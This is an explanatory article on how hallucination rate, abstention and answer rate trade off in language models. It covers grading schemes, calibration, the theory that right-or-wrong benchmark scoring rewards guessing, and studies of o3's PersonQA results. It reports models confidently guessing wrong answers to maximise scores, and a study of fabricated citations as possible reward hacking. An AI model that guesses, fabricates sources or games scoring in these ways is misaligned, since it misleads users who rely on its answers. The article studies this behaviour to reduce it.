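# Tradeoffs between hallucination reduction, abstention and answer rate in language models

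## What do hallucination rate, abstention and answer rate measure, and how are they linked?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more of it. When asked a factual question, it sometimes presents a plausible but false statement as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. A model can avoid some hallucinations by abstaining, which means giving no answer because it does not know one, usually with a phrase such as "I don't know". But the answers a model is unsure of include correct ones as well as false ones, so withholding them all prevents some hallucinations but also loses some correct answers. Several percentages describe this tradeoff, and more than one of them is called the "hallucination rate".

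### Correct, wrong, abstained

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a grading scheme that several later tests have adopted. Its test, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that two people reached independently. A second language model compares every response with that answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play when the Netherlands met Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk probably scored too, because a false statement counts as incorrect even when it is hedged. Saying "I don't know" or suggesting that the user look the match up online counts as not attempted.

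Tests of short factual questions count wrong answers as hallucinations, because a grader who has only a reference answer can't tell which errors are hallucinations and which are not. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the lack of an agreed definition of hallucination, and reserves the word for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it has been given. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and after the 2024 Paris Games it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong, but it isn't a hallucination under this definition.

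Abstention is a behavior, so it differs from ignorance: a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess. It also differs from declining a harmful request, although *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" for both kinds of declining.

### One model, one hundred questions

A hypothetical model faces 100 questions of three kinds, which it can distinguish. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 familiar questions, 60% on each of 30 partly familiar ones and 15% on each of 30 obscure ones. If it answers everything, it gets on average 60.5 right (38 + 18 + 4.5) and 39.5 wrong. It could instead skip the obscure questions, or answer only the familiar ones.

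| | Answers everything | Skips the obscure | Answers only the familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60.5 | 56 | 38 |
| Wrong | 39.5 | 14 | 2 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Answer rate (answered ÷ all questions) | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 60.5% | 56% | 38% |
| Wrong-answer rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 39.5% | 14% | 2% |
| Risk (wrong ÷ answered) | 39.5% | 20% | 5% |
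| Wrong ÷ all responses that are not correct | 100% | 32% | 3% |

The answer rate, or coverage in the technical literature, is the share of questions that the model answers, rightly or wrongly. Accuracy counts an abstention as a failure. A developer can use the wrong-answer rate to estimate how many falsehoods to expect from a hundred questions. Risk is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, so it helps a user judge how far to trust an answer. The ratio in the last row measures how often the model guesses when it has no right answer to give.

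Papers use "hallucination rate" for at least two of these measures. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions and reports risk separately. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, and *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divide wrong answers by all responses that are not correct, including abstentions (the last row). The model that skips the obscure questions therefore has a hallucination rate of 14% by the first definition and 32% by the second, while its risk is 20%. The gap can be far wider. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 99 right has a rate of 1% by the first definition but 100% by the second, because its only response that is not correct is a wrong answer.

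The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. In the SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku gave wrong answers to 19.6% of all questions, about a third of the 60.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Haiku abstained on three quarters of the questions. When the models did answer, Haiku was wrong about four times in five and GPT-4o about three times in five, so an answer from GPT-4o was more likely to be correct.

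Simple arithmetic ties the measures together:

wrong-answer rate = answer rate − accuracy = answer rate × risk

The model that skips the obscure questions gets 70 − 56 = 14 questions wrong, or 0.70 × 20% = 14%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) concludes that a model's knowledge limits how many questions it can get right, so if it answers more than that, the extra answers must be wrong.

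### When an answer is worth giving

Which of the three policies is best depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost L points, where L is the error penalty. If the model has a probability p of being right, then answering earns it on average

p − (1 − p)L

and this is more than the zero for abstaining whenever p is greater than L/(1 + L). That fraction is the answering threshold, t.

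Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived this rule as the best policy for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with a loss of 1 for an error and c for a rejection, so the system should reject when its most likely label has a probability of at most 1 − c. The points scheme is the same rule in different units. An abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + L points less. Dividing both by 1 + L gives c = 1/(1 + L), so the threshold 1 − c is L/(1 + L).

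Here are the total scores of the three policies at three penalties, with the best in bold:

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Answers everything | Skips the obscure | Answers only the familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | **60.5** | 56 | 38 |
| 1 | 50% | 21 | **42** | 36 |
| 3 | 75% | −58 | 14 | **32** |

Each policy scores best once, even though the model's knowledge stays the same. The model should stop answering the obscure questions when the penalty passes about 0.18, the half-remembered ones when it passes 1.5, and the familiar ones when it passes 19.

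Wei and colleagues suggest a penalty of this kind for SimpleQA. With L at 9, a model's total is positive only if at least 90% of its answers are right, and none of the models they tested achieved this. They also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right, and warn that a model always gains by guessing when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold is usually lower than that, because under their formula one more answer raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the F-score so far. In the example, the three policies score 0.61, 0.66 and 0.54, so skipping the obscure questions ranks first, however harmful a wrong answer would be in practice.

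Over-abstention means abstaining on a question that the model would have got right. The model that answers only the familiar questions abstains on 60, of which it would have got 22.5 right. Whether that is a mistake depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 3, abstaining on all 60 is the right decision despite the lost correct answers, because the other 37.5 would have been wrong. At a penalty of 1, the model should have answered the half-remembered questions, and it needlessly lost 18 correct answers by abstaining on them.

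*Do I Really Know?* (2026) sorts questions into four categories: known and answered, unknown and answered, unknown and declined, and known and declined. The last category is over-abstention, which is hard to measure because a tester has to find out what the model would have said. One way is to discourage the model from abstaining. The instructions in Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* do this with the words "This is a guessing game, not a test" and an assurance that errors carry no penalty. An answer rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, and two published figures for one model can differ simply because their instructions differed.

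### Moving along the curve and improving it

As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the model goes from answering everything to answering nothing. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against answer rate across these thresholds. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the curve to deep networks, following earlier work on simpler classifiers. They gave each of an image classifier's predictions a confidence score and replaced those below a cut-off with "don't know". On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% (allowing the classifier five guesses per picture) with 99.9% probability, while the classifier still labelled almost 60% of the pictures.

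On the 100-question model's curve, risk rises from 5% at an answer rate of 40% to 20% at 70% and 39.5% at 100%. Making the model more cautious moves it down this curve, so it gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. A developer may define the goal by setting a penalty for abstaining, a maximum risk, or a minimum answer rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three goals lead to the same type of strategy, which is to answer when the chance of error is below some cut-off, abstain when it is above, and choose at random, if needed, only when it is exactly at the cut-off.

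The wrong-answer rate can fall without any judgement about which answers are likely to be wrong. If the model answers all 100 questions and 30 of the answers are then deleted at random, an average of 42.35 right and 27.65 wrong answers remain. The wrong-answer rate drops from 39.5% to 27.65%, and wrong answers as a share of the responses that are not correct drop from 100% to 48%. Risk stays at 39.5%, because that share of the remaining answers is still wrong. Deleting the 30 obscure answers instead would have left 56 right and 14 wrong. Getting down to two wrong answers by random deletion would mean deleting about 95 of the 100, which leaves three right answers, compared with 38 for the model that picks out the familiar questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to single-number scores and compares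 methods only at equal answer rates.

They point out that, at a fixed answer rate, risk can fall only if the model gets more of its answers right or gets better at picking out the wrong ones to withhold. At 55 answers, the 100-question model answers all the familiar questions and half of the half-remembered ones, getting 47 right and 8 wrong. If it learns the facts behind ten of the obscure questions, so that they become familiar, it makes 4.5 errors at 55 answers instead of 8, and 31.5 instead of 39.5 when it answers everything. If instead its knowledge stays the same but it learns to split the half-remembered questions into 15 that it has a 90% chance of getting right and 15 that it has a 30% chance of getting right, it makes only 3.5 errors at 55 answers. It still makes 39.5 when it answers everything, because it is no longer choosing which answers to withhold.

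Zhang and colleagues put both effects into one equation for the risk r at answer rate c:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the risk before any abstention, and G_ans is the net number of answers the method corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer. When the 100-question model skips the obscure questions, r₀ is 0.395, c is 0.7, G_ans is zero and G_dis is 25.5/30, or 0.85. The resulting risk is 0.20. Deleting answers at random gives a G_dis of only 0.395, so the risk stays at 0.395.

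In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference description in 38.80% of their responses. Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of all responses and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained more. Caution alone can't easily explain this difference, because to reach Llama's figures by abstaining, Gemma would have to withhold nearly half of its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

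### Calibration, and why it is not enough

The threshold rule assumes that the model has a reliable probability to compare with t. A model is well calibrated if its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right, so 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They asked models to state a percentage with each answer, and they also asked the same question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Accuracy rose with confidence on both measures, but the stated percentages were consistently too high.

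Such overconfidence lowers a model's score. If the 100-question model estimated its chance of getting each obscure question right at 80%, it would answer them even at a penalty of 3, and lose 72 points by doing so. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* makes the general point that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when its input probabilities contain errors.

Even a well-calibrated model can have confidence scores that don't help it choose which answers to withhold. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for selection because it is the same for every answer. Selection requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual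 measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

The 100-question model has an AUROC of about 0.87, which is higher than real models typically reach. Yona and colleagues found that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting the errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. It became negligible only at 0.95 and above, and they know of no method that reaches that level on questions that depend on knowledge.

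Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good discrimination. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found a low correlation between the two, close to zero for some confidence measures. A developer can often repair calibration easily by rescaling the confidence scores afterwards, but if the rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, the model still withholds the same answers at any given answer rate. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude that such rescaling does little to bring the curve closer to the best possible one, and that doing so requires a method that reorders the answers.

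Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, shows how much can depend on the order in which confidence scores rank a model's answers. He tested models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages, and measured what share of the African-language questions they could answer without exceeding their English error rate. On the main test, that share was 7.6%. Rescaling the scores separately for each language reduced the calibration error but did not change the share. Rescaling does make a cut-off easier to set, because a developer who wants a 75% threshold needs answers scored at 75% to be correct about 75% of the time.

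## Why do models guess when they do not know?

A model that has never read a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. By the threshold rule, the guess is worth making only if the error penalty is below 1/364, or about 0.003. Models often guess anyway. In May 2025 the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

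*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by three researchers from OpenAI and one from the Georgia Institute of Technology, attributes guessing to how models are trained and tested. It was later published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The researchers prove that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, leads to false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. Later training could remove these false statements, and does remove many. But most popular tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a developer who picks the model with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses.

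### How true text produces false statements

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible passage and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Kalai and colleagues link text generation to the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now make up a quiz. Half of its statements come from truthful text, as often as they occur there, and the other half are errors picked evenly from E. Any language model can take this quiz, because it already has a probability for each statement. It labels a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E| (one divided by the number of errors) and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

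error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the quiz that it labels wrongly. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces the statements it rates above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in truthful text. When both correction terms are small, the error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate. Vempala summarizes the result in a short talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by saying that "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate".

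The factor of two arises because the quiz gives half its weight to true statements and half to false ones. If the model labels a false statement valid, its probability of producing that statement is above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the model instead labels some true statements invalid, and these make up 30% of truthful text, they make up 15% of the quiz. When δ is zero, the model must also produce statements from below the cut-off 30% of the time. Very little of that output can be true, because there are at most |V| true statements and each one below the cut-off has a probability of 1/|E| or less. Nearly all of the 30% is therefore false, which is again about twice the 15%.

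The bound can be very tight, as a single birthday shows. If the person's date of birth is missing from the training text, nothing there favors any day, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. One statement is valid and 364 are errors, which puts the cut-off at 1/364. All 365 dates fall just below it, so the model labels them all invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the quiz, so its misclassification rate is 0.5. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

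### Why a model that always abstains escapes the bound

The theorem allows for models that produce no falsehoods, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything, because δ can be large. Suppose the truthful text always gives the date and the model always answers "I don't know", which counts as a valid response. The model then produces its one high-probability response 100% of the time, although the text contains it 0% of the time. δ is therefore 1, and the right-hand side of the inequality is below zero, so the inequality doesn't require any errors. A model that only recites its training examples also has a large δ, because it produces them far more often than fresh text from the same source would contain them.

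Both are very bad at predicting text, which pretraining teaches models to do. The usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log(probability) over the passages that actually occur. A model that gives those passages no probability has an infinite loss. If a model puts even slightly too much or too little total probability on its high-probability statements, multiplying all of their probabilities by a common factor and renormalizing would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of the loss with respect to that factor. The slope is zero at any local minimum, so a well-pretrained model should have a δ close to zero and can't avoid the bound by having a large δ.

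Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration. This differs from the match between confidence and accuracy that helps a model decide when to answer. A chatbot that abstains whenever it is unsure may be very well calibrated in that everyday sense and still have a large δ, because it produces "I don't know" much more often than its training text does. This explains how they can want models that recognize their own uncertainty and also write that models which don't hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated". The preprint includes some evidence that later training can weaken the calibration produced by pretraining. It reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

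Adding more "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the bound, which the proof shows holds however much of it the text contains. A pretrained model copies how often writers abstain on a given question, and writers abstain when *they* don't know the answer. An obituary writer, for example, knows when the deceased was born and gives the date. A model that hasn't read that obituary has still learned that obituaries give a date, even though it doesn't know the right one.

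### Facts that appear only once

Calculating the bound requires an estimate of how much of the relevant text concerns facts the model hasn't seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this share by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in a sample by the total number of mentions in it. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a training set are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further mentions will concern birthdays that aren't in the set. This works because, if one mention is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest contain nothing about that person's birthday.

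Kalai and colleagues call this fraction the singleton rate. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern in the data would let anyone work out. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning method that uses N training examples produces a model with

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The error rate here is the wrong-answer rate, since its denominator includes abstentions.

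Summaries usually simplify this result to say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The full formula approaches that figure only with a lot of data. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates, δ at zero and a million examples, it guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7%. With a hundred million examples, the guaranteed minimum rises to 18%. A model could memorize every birthday in its training data and, for everyone else, abstain as often as the text does and otherwise guess evenly among the 365 dates. It would have a δ of zero and, with a hundred million examples, an error rate of at most about 20.1%. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate that a model calibrated in this way can achieve.

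The central step of the proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows that a model classifies unseen facts no better than chance. Training can't depend on a birthday that isn't in the data, so the true date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. If the model labels a fraction q of the dates valid, it rejects the true date with probability 1 − q and accepts a randomly chosen wrong date with probability q. The classification quiz weights true and wrong dates equally, so the model's error rate is (1 − q + q)/2, or one half, whatever q is. Doubling this gives an error rate of one on every unseen fact that the model is expected to answer.

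This fits how rarely models get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear often in the text. Models do much worse on details that might appear only in a single obituary or a set of town meeting notes. False references to books and articles fit less well. Publications tend to appear in many places, such as CVs, publishers' pages and other papers, so their singleton rate should be low, yet fake references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues answer that their result is a lower bound on errors, so other causes can add more. For example, neural networks may be poor at storing lists of titles.

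The general bound also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, because a model can fail the quiz for other reasons. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3. The word is in every prompt, so missing data doesn't explain the error. The model processes the word in chunks (D/EEP/SEE/K) and has trouble with the letters inside them. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems that are too hard to compute.

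### Tests of the singleton result

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem, which did not include questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Miao and Kearns tested this version in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), which PNAS published in February 2026. They controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data and measured how many of a model's statements were false.

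The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. This share was only about half the singleton rate, which is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

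They also fine-tuned four older language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, data with fewer singletons led to fewer hallucinations. Then they kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples. If the theory is right, this should make fewer hallucinations possible. In the smallest T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a specific fact stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

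The 40% figure is not a good guide to today's chatbots. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer to them in design, late repetition increased hallucinations and early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The study supports the direction of the relationship for simple, structured facts in small models, and Kalai and colleagues say only that it "largely corroborates" the theory. The study is also not entirely independent of Kalai and colleagues. PNAS lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, and Miao and Kearns thank both of them for discussions.

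### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, although results like these have encouraged headlines saying that chatbots will never stop hallucinating. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem applies to models that imitate text, and later training can make a model depart from that imitation. Vempala thinks such training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

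The database that Kalai and colleagues describe avoids hallucinations, but it would answer very few of the questions people ask. They also summarize related proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) about the conflict between validity and breadth. A model has validity if it avoids invalid output, and breadth if it can produce the full range of valid output. The proofs show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text. The second failure is known as mode collapse. Hallucination still isn't inevitable, because a model that is allowed to stay silent can always achieve validity by giving up breadth, much as the database does.

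*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025), the blog post that accompanied the preprint, adds that recognizing a model's limits can be easier than overcoming them. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

### Why abstaining never wins under right-or-wrong scoring

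If later training can teach a model to abstain, something has to explain why it so often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers keep score. Most tests award 1 point for a correct response and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule guessing always has the higher expected score, and the proof takes four steps:

1. At least one of the possible answers is correct, and the number of possible answers is finite.
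2. The probabilities that the model attaches to those answers being correct therefore add up to at least 1.
3. At least one answer must then have a probability p greater than zero.
4. Giving that answer earns p points on average, and abstaining earns exactly 0.

When a test gives credit for correct answers and no penalty for wrong ones, guessing raises a model's expected score, regardless of how the model works or how little it knows. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers gets about one right and 364 wrong on average, which still beats the zero scored by a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

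Greater accuracy alone won't stop models from guessing. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100% in real use because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Web search reduces the number of facts a model doesn't know, but when a search fails, the model must still either guess or abstain, and right-or-wrong scoring still favours guessing.

The proof assumes that abstaining is never the correct response, but on some tests it is. One item in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing. The correct answer to the question of who probably planted the bomb is that one can't tell.

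### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues looked at four well-known leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own test. After removing duplicates, they had ten benchmarks.

| What earns credit | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
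|---|---|---|
| The right option or an exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| An answer equivalent to the reference | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), Humanity's Last Exam (partly multiple choice) | None |
| Following the instructions, such as a word limit | IFEval | None |
| A software fix that passes its tests | SWE-bench | None |
| A grade from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | A little |

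WildBench, the only exception, uses real conversations between people and chatbots. Even there, guessing probably scores higher than saying "I don't know". Under the grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, and that description fits "I don't know" fairly well. A "fair" response gets a 5 or 6 even if it contains factual errors or hallucinations. Several of the other tests also use a language model to compare answers, and such graders sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, which further rewards guessing.

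Ten benchmarks is a small sample, although Kalai and colleagues chose them for their prominence, not their scoring. HELM includes many tests besides the five on its main leaderboard, and some of those accept "I don't know". The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, but this does not make it a counterexample, because a model that got every question wrong and gave 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

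Kalai and colleagues think that developers can't solve the problem just by looking at tests made specifically for hallucination, because these are outnumbered by benchmarks that reward guessing. They contrast hallucination with an overused opening such as "Certainly", which a developer can measure with a single test and remove without affecting any other score. Cutting down on guesses, however, lowers the score on nearly every major benchmark.

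### The same knowledge, different willingness to answer

Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA. They first used the ordinary prompt, then added that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini, told to guess | GPT-5-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 21.8% |
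| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| Abstained | 2.6% | 63.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Risk (wrong ÷ answered) | 79% | 57% | 80% | 78% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini wins on accuracy by 4.6 points. It also gives almost four times as many wrong answers. With an error penalty of L, the scores per hundred questions are

o4-mini: 20.6 − 76.8L
GPT-5-mini: 16.0 − 20.8L

and they are equal when L is 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. Any higher penalty puts GPT-5-mini ahead. To prefer o4-mini, one has to consider a wrong answer less than a twelfth as bad as a right answer is good. At a penalty of 0.25 the scores are 1.4 and 10.8. At a penalty of 1 they are −56.2 and −4.8, so GPT-5-mini is far ahead, but a model that never answered would beat them both.

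OpenAI published a similar comparison in 2025, in which o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while the newer model answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. If a correct answer earns one point, a penalty of just over 0.04 points per wrong answer is enough to rank the newer model higher.

When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 98.5% of the questions instead of 36.8%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly but significantly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy under the ordinary prompt therefore came from more frequent abstention, not from a lower ability to answer correctly. It had also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Under the ordinary prompt, 43% of its answers were right, compared with fewer than one in ten of those added by the instruction. The added answers, on 61.7% of the questions, raised correct answers by 5.8 percentage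 points and wrong ones by 55.9, so abstaining had avoided about ten errors for each correct answer lost.

Ordinary accuracy counts the one correct answer but not the ten errors. A further experiment with four larger models showed the same problem, as a simple method for reducing hallucinations lowered the accuracy of all four.

### Does grading actually cause the guessing?

The proof identifies the best strategy for a test-taker who wants the highest possible score. The claim that something makes a language model act like that test-taker is separate from the proof and rests on inference.

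Benchmark scoring could encourage guessing in two ways. A developer may train a model directly on questions with right-or-wrong rewards, so that lucky guesses reinforce guessing. Or a developer may compare several candidate models, training methods or data sets and keep whichever scores best, which works against methods that make models more cautious. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimize scores throughout development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, and three of the four researchers are in a good position to know. The paper notes that Google and OpenAI report many of the ten benchmarks when they release models, which suggests the benchmarks matter. But it doesn't measure how much the scores influence training, or how many fewer wrong answers models would give if the scoring changed. OpenAI's own post concedes that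 evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

The SimpleQA comparison shows that accuracy can rank a more reliable model below a less reliable one. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which had lower accuracy on the test and a far lower wrong-answer rate, at a time when right-or-wrong benchmarks dominated, so the pressure to score well on them can't have been irresistible. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models and that training on human feedback has helped, but they claim that grading makes further progress harder.

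Human feedback may also encourage models to guess. Developers often train a chatbot on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but adds that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and that the reward model trained on their choices learns the same bias. If so, a developer could rewrite every benchmark to stop rewarding guesses and still end up with a model that guesses.

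The main point of a recent response to the theory, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), is that these causes are hard to separate. Naboulsi writes that Kalai and colleagues name two reasons for hallucination, a lack of knowledge and an incentive not to abstain, but don't separate them empirically. He presents his study as a complement to theirs, not a correction.

Naboulsi registered his predictions in advance, then put 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine to twelve open-weight models and checked whether the works they cited existed. The twelve included pretrained models and later versions of the same models after further training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the pretrained models to 56.7% in the later versions. When the prompt requested citations, the change in fabrication was 47.8 percentage points higher for the later versions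 than for the pretrained models. Requesting a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length alone can't explain the result.

The results so far are consistent with later training rewarding answers that merely seem well supported. But Naboulsi's most specific prediction, that the increase would be concentrated where fabrication is most tempting, failed. Another possible explanation is that later training teaches models to follow instructions, so they supply sources when asked. Telling the models that they could abstain hardly helped, since they almost never did. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the rewards are to blame is "possibly, but not proven". He concludes that researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the fabrication changes with it to settle the question.

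## Why did OpenAI's o3 hallucinate more than o1?

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, then o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025. All three went through reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching the right final answer after a written chain of thought. o3 was more capable than o1, but it gave twice as many wrong answers on a test of facts about people. OpenAI (2025) reported this result in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which covers the models' safety tests, and wrote that "more research is needed" to understand the cause.

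### What the PersonQA figures measure

The test, PersonQA, is OpenAI's own, and the system card describes it in one sentence as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people. A few days after the release, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI had shared no further details as far as he could tell. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a margin of error, because they don't know how many questions there are. They also don't know whether the model is told it may abstain.

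OpenAI reports an accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for each model, but the card doesn't give the denominator of the hallucination rate. OpenAI's later *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains the rate as whether the model answered the question incorrectly, which makes it a share of all questions. A SimpleQA result in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms this. The 26% hallucination rate listed there for a small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, adds up to 100% with its 22% accuracy and the 52% abstention rate that OpenAI published alongside the preprint by Kalai and colleagues. Counting only the questions the model answered, the error rate would be 54%.

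OpenAI's hallucination rate is therefore the wrong-answer rate, and adding it to the accuracy gives the answer rate. These are the PersonQA results from April 2025, without web search:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong-answer rate (OpenAI's "hallucination rate") | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Answer rate | 63% | 92% | 84% |
| Risk (wrong ÷ answered) | 25% | 36% | 57% |

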